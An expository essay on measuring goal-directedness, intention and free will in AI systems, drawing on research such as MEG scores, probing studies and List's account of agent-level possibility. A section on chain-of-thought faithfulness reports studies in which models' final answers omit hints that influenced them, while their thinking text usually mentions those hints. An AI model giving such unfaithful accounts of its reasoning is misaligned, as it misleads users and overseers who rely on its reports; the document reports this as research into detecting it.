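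The corridor robot without a sensor has two options, worth −14 and −15. Suppose it takes the better one, the short corridor, on 90% of trips. The formula gives P_β(short) = 1/(1 + e^−β), which equals 0.9 when β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The average log probability of the robot's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random prediction would give ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), or 0.53 bits.

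| Share of trips by the better corridor | Score in nats | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

If the blockage rate is 25%, both corridors are worth −15. The formula then gives each a probability of one half whatever the value of β, so the score is log(1/2) − log(1/2) = 0. The score is 0 even if the robot takes the short corridor every time, because its choices don't change its expected trip time and so provide no evidence that it is trying to save time.

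The top row of the table shows that consistently doing badly can score as highly as doing well, because neither is likely to be an accident. For example, if the robot's utility were minus the square of the minutes, the long corridor would be better, but a robot that took the short one on 90% of trips would still score 0.37 for that utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random, which would distinguish doing badly from doing well.

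An observer who does not know a system's goal can measure its goal-directedness under each utility function in a class and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards the system for doing whatever it does. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. The observer can avoid the problem by defining utility over variables that exclude the system's actions.

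One test of the goal-directedness score used simulated agents that had to reach a corner of a grid without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew them off course. The more often an agent moved at random, the closer its score came to zero. Enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered an optimal agent's score for that goal from 37.8 to 18.9 nats, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. But the highest score over a wide class of utility functions stayed between 32 and 36 nats, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal narrower than the full four squares explained its path better.

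### Separating willingness from capability in language models

A robot that takes the better corridor on only 80% of trips may be bad at estimating blockages or may not be trying very hard. MEG gives it the same low score in either case. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

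GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's capabilities − random result).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its capabilities allow, even if it performs badly, and 0 if it does no better than random choice. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choice would give 15 cm on average, and the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

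To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first test it on parts of the task. In one test, the model only has to estimate a block's height from measurements that vary randomly around the true value, and it may measure as often as it likes. The researchers record its errors, then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They compare the simulated towers with those the model builds when measuring is only the first step of the task.

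In other tasks, the model must divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or choose a division and then build the towers. In the building task, random actions replace 20% of the model's actions, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears in the updates. A final task combines measuring, planning and building. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

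Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most did not fully use their capabilities, even when tasks involved no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the measuring and combined tasks, but the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain. The shortfall often came from taking too few measurements. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

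This supports the distinction between ability and its use, but "unwillingness" may be too strong a term for the gap. Combining several steps may take a skill that tests of the individual steps don't measure. For example, a model may estimate heights well when asked, yet fail to notice that a larger task depends on accurate heights. Everitt and colleagues found that the gap differed from the decline in performance that comes with longer contexts, which rules out one alternative explanation but not all of them.

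The scores are also a poor guide to current models. Companies have replaced all eight tested models with newer ones, many of which reason at length before acting. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests on newer models.

### Looking for goals inside a model

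A model might also choose badly because it misjudges its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, and was shown the whole map as text.

The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply relying on a habit such as moving right. It also succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key on 17% of runs. They suggest it may have learned to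 associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% to 76% of squares from activity recorded just before the model began to reason. The resulting map was blurred, but it usually put the model and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers treated this map as the model's beliefs about the grid and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the map.

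These results suggest that many of the mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of the matches may be coincidental, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also matched the best moves on the real grid more often than they matched the best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

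The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This worked only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They found information about the goal with the probes, but did not establish that this information caused the model's moves.

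All the main results come from one fairly small model on one kind of task. In a side test, Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B did poorly, and so did the much more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking, which kept retracing its path and heading into known dead ends. The researchers did not probe GPT-5.1-Thinking's internal activity, so it is still unknown whether more capable models contain similar maps.

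### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so searching for it is no better than wandering at random. They argue that the behavioural definition therefore makes any system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, as it does the robot when both corridors are equally good. They accept this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed.

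This reply is weak if a score of zero means only that there is no evidence of goal-directedness, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may well be looking for cheese. An observer can find out by adding cheese and moving it, which is the kind of change Kenton and colleagues use in their test.

It is harder to decide how specific the description of a goal should be. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. Experiments can distinguish some of these descriptions. If the mouse runs to any cheese but ignores bread, "any cheese" predicts its behaviour better than "any food". But some further detail always remains untested. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that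 their measure scores each description separately, as it did for the wider and narrower goals on the cliff grid. A high score therefore never shows that a description is the only correct one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that choose their moves at the same time. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, so the graph of their decisions contains a loop. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

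Kenton and colleagues' framework allows for several agents by assuming that each responds optimally to the others. MEG could also treat the second mouse's habits as part of the environment and score only the first mouse, which would work as long as the second mouse did not adapt. Both solutions may be impractical for large groups of interacting systems. But this shows that goal-directedness can be too hard to calculate, not that there is nothing objective to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

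They doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect one probe to find a goal in every network. It has less bearing on Arghal and colleagues' results, which come from the activity of a single network while it performed a known task.

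The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. A measure can also depend on a choice without being arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the utility function, the variables and the environment will calculate the same MEG score for the same policy, just as two observers who use the same frame of reference will get the same speed for a train.

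### What a high score supports

The choice of variables and environment can greatly change a goal-directedness score. A robot that has no sensor and always takes the short corridor scores 0.69 nats, the maximum, for the goal of saving time. If it has a working sensor and still always takes the short corridor, it scores less than 0.01 nats even though its movements are the same, because a robot trying to save time would have used the sensor's reading. A claim about the robot's goal-directedness therefore has to specify what it could observe, what it could do, and which goal it was scored on.

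A high score is evidence that a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour much better than chance in a particular environment. It does not show that the system represents the goal internally or will pursue it elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the environment can change the score, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different places.

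Better measures of behaviour may not remove this limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves bounds on what an observer can learn about an agent by watching it. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, differences between the agent's internal model and the real environment, and shifts to unfamiliar conditions, strictly limit what an observer can infer about the agent's goals. For example, the robot in the building where the fastest route is always the best lit could score 0.69 both for saving time and for staying in the light.

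## Intentions and reasoning inside a decision model

Even if an observer has correctly identified the corridor robot's goal and probabilities, the expected-utility calculation leaves out how the robot arrived at its estimates and what happens after it chooses. Once the robot has chosen a corridor, it has to keep to it for ten minutes or more, and it may plan other actions around that choice, such as telling the packing station when to expect the crate.

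The calculation also gives each outcome a single utility, without separating what the robot is trying to achieve from what it merely expects to happen. If its wheels scuff the floor of the short corridor, the scuffing is part of the outcome, just as the ten-minute trip is.

### Intentions as commitments

Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, describes decision theory as based on preferences and information. A decision may produce an intention, but the calculation does not include earlier intentions. Omitting them would lose nothing if an intention were just a suitable combination of beliefs and desires, as many philosophers influenced by Donald Davidson have held.

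The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are a separate kind of state. In his view, people are planning agents, who settle on a course of action in advance and let it guide their later conduct. An intention commits a person partly by moving them to act, whereas someone can have a desire for years and never act on it. It also commits them by constraining what they think about afterward. People can have contradictory desires without being irrational, but their intentions should be consistent with each other and with their beliefs. People should also eventually settle on the means to their ends, unlike the student in Roy's example, who intends to finish a PhD in four years but never forms any intention about how to do it.

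An agent's existing plans act as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility", removing options that conflict with them before the agent compares the rest. These plans are usually incomplete. Cariani's example in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* is someone who plans to cook pasta at the weekend and intends to buy cheese, but not a particular number of grams.

Commitments help because agents have limited time and computing power. An agent that could instantly compare every option would have much less need for a filter. The corridor robot, with two options, hardly needs one, but a robot that schedules 500 deliveries might. Commitments also help agents coordinate, since an agent can plan on the assumption that it will do what it intends, although predicting its own choices raises other problems.

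### Belief-desire-intention models

In the late 1980s, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this theory into a design for artificial agents, later known as IRMA. It is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its current plans and a library of plans it knows how to carry out. When a new option comes up, the agent first checks it against its current plans and normally drops it if they conflict. It then deliberates about the remaining options and adds the one it chooses to its plans as a new intention. The design does not specify how the agent deliberates, but Cariani assumes that it calculates something like expected value. On that assumption, the decision model is one component of a larger reasoning system.

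The agent also needs a way to change its mind. In another of Cariani's examples, a person has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. The concert conflicts with the plan, so the filter would normally exclude it. A "filter override" can put it back among the options, though the person may still decide to go to New York. If they choose the concert, they have to revise the rest of the plan, for example by cancelling the hotel.

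The override has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well reconsider everything all the time. It must also be an imperfect guide to what the agent would decide, because a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect, provided the agent can check that respect with almost no effort. For example, a delivery robot might reconsider its route if its map shows a much shorter one, before it has estimated the chance that the shorter route is blocked.

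BDI logics describe such agents in a formal language, with operators for what an agent believes, desires and intends. Axioms can express norms, such as the rule that an agent must not intend both to take the short corridor and to avoid it. Some logicians have also studied how an agent should revise its intentions, by analogy with how it should revise its beliefs.

Cariani argues that it matters little to designers whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires, since intentions can have a distinct role in the design either way. But a trained neural network has no component that its designers have labelled "intentions". Ward, MacDermott and colleagues object in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that BDI models usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. This makes the models unsuitable for finding out what a machine learning system intends.

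### Adding plans to expected utility

In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy adds a filter to a standard decision model. An intention is a set of outcomes, and the agent aims to get one of them. The agent keeps an option only if the probability of an intended outcome is at least *p* in every state of the world. It then chooses among the remaining options according to its preferences. At *p* = 0 the filter removes nothing, and at *p* = 1 it removes every option that could fail to produce an intended outcome.

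Suppose the robot intends to deliver its crate within 20 minutes and treats a blockage as a random event with a known probability. It has an 80% chance of arriving on time by the short corridor and a 100% chance by the long one. If the filter's threshold p is 0.75, both corridors remain, and the robot takes the short one because it has the higher expected utility. If p is 0.9, the filter removes the short corridor, and the robot takes the long one despite its lower expected utility.

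An observer could explain the second choice without an intention by adding a penalty of 6 for late delivery. The short corridor would then score −14 − 0.2 × 6 = −15.2, just below the long corridor's −15. If a clear trip through the short corridor took 9 minutes instead of 10, its score would rise to −14.4, and a robot that maximised this utility would switch to it. The robot with the filter would stay with the long corridor, because the chance of being late would still be 20%. A larger penalty would also keep the utility-maximising robot in the long corridor, so telling the two robots apart might take tests with several trip times and blockage rates.

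Filtering also creates a mathematical problem. If p is above 0, the remaining options no longer satisfy continuity, one of the axioms that Roy uses to show that an agent maximises expected utility. He recovers the result only for special cases in which every removed option has an equally good one among those that remain. The agent could instead keep all the options and rank the unwanted ones last, but it would still have to consider every option, which the filter was supposed to avoid.

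Plans can also simplify a decision by determining which details the agent can ignore. In Roy's model, the agent groups options that are likely to achieve its plan in the same way. For example, a robot choosing between two packing stations could treat all the routes that will probably reach the first one as a single option. It would compare individual routes only after choosing a station.

### Intended and merely foreseen effects

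Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, or its reason for choosing as it does, which is a different kind of intention from Bratman's. Their main example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but this is not why he starts it.

Under their first version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage costs him 4, and he does not care about the car. Starting the fire is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. Bob intends a particular effect of the fire if leaving the garage alone would be worth at least 6 to him with that effect guaranteed.

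| Effect guaranteed without Bob's fire | Value of leaving the garage alone | Does Bob intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| He receives the insurance payment | 10 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |
| The garage burns down, and the insurer pays | 10 − 4 = 6 | Yes, as a means to the payment |

In a causal influence diagram, the condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as under π].

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's total utility, and Y is the outcome being tested. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if Y still turned out as it does under π. The condition is true for the payment (6 ≤ 10) and false for the car (6 ≤ 0).

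The second version of the definition covers agents that act for several reasons. Suppose Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, donating is worth 7. Getting any one benefit without donating is worth only 4, but getting any two is worth 8. The definition therefore lets a set of outcomes pass the test together, as long as no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

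The third version applies the same rule to the circumstances in which an outcome occurs. Suppose a recommendation algorithm is designed to maximise viewing time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm intends the user to watch when its recommendations affect whether they do, but not when the user is asleep and the video would have kept playing whatever the algorithm recommended.

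Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. Bob's decision affects Alice's car, but no path leads from the car to his utility, so he cannot intend the effect on it. Their definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Under some legal standards, people also indirectly intend side effects that are almost certain, so Bob might still be to blame for what happens to the car.

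The diagram also has to represent the agent's own beliefs. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

### Testing the intentions of AI systems

Researchers often cannot find out what a trained system believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. As in Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, the researcher changes the environment and sees whether the system adapts. In this test the change guarantees a particular outcome, and if the system then behaves differently, that is evidence it intended the outcome.

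Researchers applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was right in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

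Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a few short conversations. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting if the user said "apple", but stopped once the user said "banana".

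Another conversation was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence named the explosive, which may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same problem could affect the aspirin example, since any new information in a prompt can change a language model's response for several reasons.

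The behavioural test is guaranteed to match the original definition only if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy whenever the alternative becomes equally good. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may come close enough to this for the test to be useful, but they acknowledge that their approach assumes a system that uses a causal model "in a robustly optimal way" and that it is unclear how far language models do this. Their conversations with GPT-4 illustrate the method but are too few to show that the model had stable intentions.

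### When a goal controls an action

A system could pass a behavioural test even if nothing inside it worked as a goal. List therefore requires causal control as well, which means that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what it does. A goal state controls an action if the action would change with the goal and would stay the same under small physical differences. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, express this idea as two counterfactuals, which can be applied to a goal as follows:

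1. If the goal state were present, the action would occur, even if the physical details were slightly different.
2. If the goal state were absent, the action would not occur.

*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, an earlier paper by List and Menzies, illustrates the idea with research by Richard Andersen's team at Caltech. The team recorded neurons that encode a monkey's intention to reach for something. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guesses. Many different firing patterns produce the same average, so the same intention can occur with different patterns. If one neuron had fired slightly earlier, the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target. The exact pattern therefore fails the second counterfactual,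 but the intention can satisfy both.

This is a reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if a physical state is enough to produce an action, a mental state that depends on it cannot also be a cause. The same argument would apply to a neural network, whose numerical activity is enough to produce its output. List and Menzies respond that being enough for an effect is different from making the difference to it. When boiling water breaks a flask, the exact motion of the molecules is enough to break it, but the boiling makes the difference, since a slightly different motion would have broken the flask too. Kim could reply that causes have to *produce* their effects, as one billiard ball pushes another. List and Menzies think their account fits science better, because experiments show what depends on what, not an extra causal force.

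An experimenter could test both counterfactuals on a neural network that steers a robot to either the packing station or the charger. The experimenter would first find internal activity that differs between the two goals, then replace the "packing station" activity with "charger" activity, leaving the robot's position and map unchanged. If the goal controls the action, the robot should turn towards the charger.

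To test the other counterfactual, the experimenter would keep the goal the same but vary the activity that encodes it. The experimenter could record many runs in which the robot is going to the packing station, perhaps after differently worded instructions, and swap the goal-related activity between runs. The robot should still go to the packing station after each swap. If it often changed direction, its action would depend on finer details of the activity than which goal it encodes.

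Such a test could still mislead. Replacing activity might put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, or change its estimate of its location as well as its goal. Arghal and colleagues could change their grid agent's moves only by altering all the layers at once, so it is hard to tell which information was responsible. The result would also depend on which physical differences the experimenter counted as small.

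### Whether written reasoning explains a model's actions

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text looks like the reasoning that a decision model omits, but it explains the language model's action only if it is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that led to the action.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a wrong answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint probably influenced it, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out the real influences on their answers, and were faithful only 25% of the time for some types of hint.

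*Lie to Me* (2026) used hints to test newer open-weight models, whose parameters are public. It compared the thinking text the models wrote first with the answers they then gave users.

| Model | Thinking texts that acknowledge the hint | Answers that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had some of the widest gaps. Their answers almost never revealed the hint, but their thinking text usually did. The percentages come from a keyword search, so they measure the gap only roughly. A model can mention a hint without saying it relied on it. Two automated methods for judging faithfulness gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking rules.

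Even a chain of thought that mentions the hint may not have produced the answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes how Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as another language model that read the full text, and probes applied afterwards did better. This suggests that the hint's influence is often detectable before the reasoning begins, but the early probes could be picking up a tendency that the reasoning can still change.

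The two counterfactuals for goals suggest a more direct test. Researchers could change a reason in the chain of thought, let the model continue, and see whether its action changes. They could also reword the text without changing its meaning, which should leave the action the same. If the action changed only when the reason did, the written reason would be affecting the action, though the text might still omit other influences.

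In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) look for those influences by translating a model's internal activity into words at each step of its written reasoning. They then train a classifier on features of these translations to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

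## Determinism and the agent's alternatives

Knowing which internal state controls a robot's choice does not settle whether the robot had a choice. According to the objection from determinism, only one row of the corridor table was ever open to it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision model lists several options and treats each of them as open to the agent.
2. A program's complete state and its input fix what it does next.
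3. If a system's state and input allow only one action, only that action is open to the system.
4. So only one option was ever open to the program, and a model with several options misdescribes it.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) relies partly on this idea to deny that AI systems have agency. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative action, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their intentions from outside and "behave deterministically". He attributes variation in ChatGPT's answers to random parameters that its developers chose to build in.

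An observer who only wants to predict the robot could give up the first premise and treat the second row as an aid to calculation. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, thinks this concedes too much. Adding or removing an option can change what decision theory predicts even if the agent never takes that option, and he finds this hard to explain unless the agent could have taken it. But an option can also affect a robot's choice just because the robot's program represents it. Suppose a robot avoids extremes, so that with three corridors on its map it takes the one with the middle travel time. If builders have walled up the slowest corridor but nobody has updated the map, that corridor still affects the robot's choice. The effect therefore doesn't show that the robot could take the option.

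### Possibility at two levels of description

Many philosophers would drop one of List's three conditions for free will, alternative possibilities, which requires that the agent could have acted otherwise. In a survey he cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers were compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and some of them reach this view by dropping that condition. Dropping it would not solve the problem for the decision model, because the model would still list a second option that the agent could not take.

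List keeps the requirement because explaining an action by an agent's goals requires assuming that the agent faced several options, evaluated them in light of those goals and picked one on that basis. People who ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction usually want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping, and answering in terms of the car's goals means treating stopping as something it could have done.

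He therefore accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. For example, suppose the blockage rate is 25%, so that the two corridors tie, and the robot's program breaks ties by reading one bit of memory left over from an unrelated calculation.

| Memory bit | Description of the robot as an agent | What the robot does |
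|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the junction, believes the blockage rate is 25%, wants to save time | Takes the short corridor |
| 1 | At the junction, believes the blockage rate is 25%, wants to save time | Takes the long corridor |

Each memory state leads to exactly one action, so the robot is deterministic at that level. It is not deterministic at the level where it is described as an agent, because that description is the same in both rows and is consistent with either action.

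List makes this precise with histories, which assign a state to every moment. A set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that match up to some moment also match forever after. A function σ maps each physical state to the agent-level state it produces, and several physical states may produce the same one. Here σ(bit 0) = σ(bit 1). The two memory histories differ from the start, so they never branch. Once σ removes the bit, they match until the junction and then separate. For List, an action is possible for an agent if the agent takes it in at least one history that matches the agent's own at the agent level up to that moment.

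Other compatibilists say that the agent could have acted otherwise because, in the relevant sense, the past or the laws of nature could have been different. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers find either claim unacceptable. List avoids both claims by holding fixed only the agent-level description of the past.

In support, he cites the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. Someone in London can reach Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of their budget. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise does not mean "in view of every physical event up to the crime", because in a deterministic world the answer would trivially be no. On this account, "open" concerns the complete state of the machine in the third premise, but concerns the agent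 in the first.

However, a coarse description can allow too much. The description of the robot as an agent leaves out its wheels, so it is consistent with a wheel jamming and sending the robot into the long corridor, which nobody would call one of the robot's options. List mentions a possible amendment, which he credits to David Storrs-Fox, under which an agent can do something only if doing it is possible at the agent level and the agent would succeed if it tried.

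### Whether the openness is only ignorance

An engineer who reads the memory bit knows which corridor the robot will take. The two possibilities at the agent level may therefore seem to reflect only what an observer doesn't know.

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, develops this objection with a probabilistic model. A system may start in any of three physical states, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each state leads to a fixed future. The second and third states produce the same agent-level state but later lead to different ones. An agent in the shared state therefore has a 37.5% chance (0.3 out of 0.8) of going one way and a 62.5% chance of going the other. This resembles List's branching, but Gebharter argues that in a deterministic world the past and the laws fix which physical state the system is in. That state should have a probability of 1 and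 the other two 0, so the branching disappears. He concludes that spreading probability over several states could explain why an agent *feels* free, but not how it could be free.

Gebharter's calculation is correct, but it assumes more than determinism. As List defines it, determinism means that each starting state has only one future, without specifying which starting state is actual. Gebharter adds the actual state and holds it fixed, and he and List disagree about whether to do so. The calculation shows that the agent can take only one action if "can" means "possible given the physical state", which List never denied.

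List told Horgan, in *Free Will Is Real*, that some people would interpret higher-level openness as merely "epistemic", or due to missing information, but that he regards it as real. In the 2012 paper he compares this openness with beliefs and desires, which also appear only at the higher level but which few people dismiss as unreal for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because after reading the bit the engineer can still say that the robot believes the blockage rate is 25%, but can no longer say without qualification that the robot might go either way.

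One claim remains true after someone reads the bit, namely that the robot's beliefs and goals leave both corridors open. This is a fact about how the robot's memory states relate to its agent-level states, and it was true before anyone looked, so the openness is more than ignorance. It is harder to show that this fact is the one that matters when people ask what an agent could have done.

*Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. The robot's options could depend on such information if a gate in the long corridor read the memory bit and opened only for a 1. A description that left out the bit would then include a route the robot could not complete if the bit were 0. List could add the gate's position to the description of the robot's surroundings, but he would need a reason for including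 that physical detail and leaving out the others.

Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu (2017) also think that the appeal to levels fails to end the deadlock between compatibilists and their opponents.

### When the description includes the rule of choice

The two-corridor example depends on the tie. If the blockage rate is 20%, the short corridor scores higher, so the program never reads the bit. The robot's beliefs, its utilities and the rule of taking the option with the highest expected utility imply that it takes the short corridor. A full decision model includes all three, so the agent-level description determines the action just as the memory does. The robot would then have alternatives only when it had no reason to prefer one of them.

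List accepts that a deterministic psychology would remove the kind of alternatives he has in mind. He doubts that anyone will find one for human beings, since genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in what people do. But this reason does not apply to the robot, whose whole psychology an engineer could write in a few lines.

List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, propose a solution that separates what an agent can do from what it endorses. In their decision-theoretic example, the agent's state includes its probabilities and utilities, and every feasible action is a possible continuation of its history. The rule of choice marks some of these continuations as endorsed. At a blockage rate of 20%, the robot can take either corridor but endorses only the short one, while at 25% it endorses both.

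They illustrate the distinction with Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities asked him to renounce his criticism of the Church. On their reading, Luther could have renounced his views but could not have endorsed doing so. So an agent with alternatives often cannot act otherwise *with endorsement*, and they do not think free will requires that ability.

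An agent can also have alternatives without endorsing any of them. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother has to choose which of her children will live, and she can endorse neither option. An agent may also be able to predict that it will stop endorsing any plan it now endorses. In a follow-up also called *Two intuitions about free will*, Rabinowicz (2024) still thinks the proposal is on the right track but says its formal model needs revision. One problem, which the original paper had raised, is that the model has agents endorse whole futures, whereas they endorse something closer to a description that many futures would fit, such as "go by the short corridor".

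The distinction works if the rule of choice is a standard that the agent can fail to meet. This is plausible for people. List points out that theories of human agency allow for weakness of will, in which people act against their own preferences, so beliefs and preferences do not fully determine what a person does. But the corridor robot's program calculates the two sums and takes the larger, so for this robot the rule is also a law of how it works. There is no possible history in which it chooses the long corridor at 20% unless something breaks.

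A trained network falls in between. Nobody wrote a maximising rule into it, and an observer may be able to say only that it takes the better corridor on 90% of trips. Both corridors then remain possible at the agent level. A system that chooses less reliably therefore has more alternatives than one that always calculates correctly. This odd result suggests that branching histories are the wrong way to identify the options in a decision table.

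### What a robot can do

John McCarthy, one of the computer scientists who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, defined a robot's options without relying on gaps in its description. In a 1969 paper with Patrick Hayes, he represented an agent and its surroundings as a system of connected machines that send each other signals according to fixed rules. To work out what one machine can do, an observer imagines disconnecting it and sending other signals in its place. Machine *p* can bring about a result G, starting from state *s*, if

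there is some sequence of outputs o₁, o₂, … that would take the rest of the system from *s* to G if *p* sent it.

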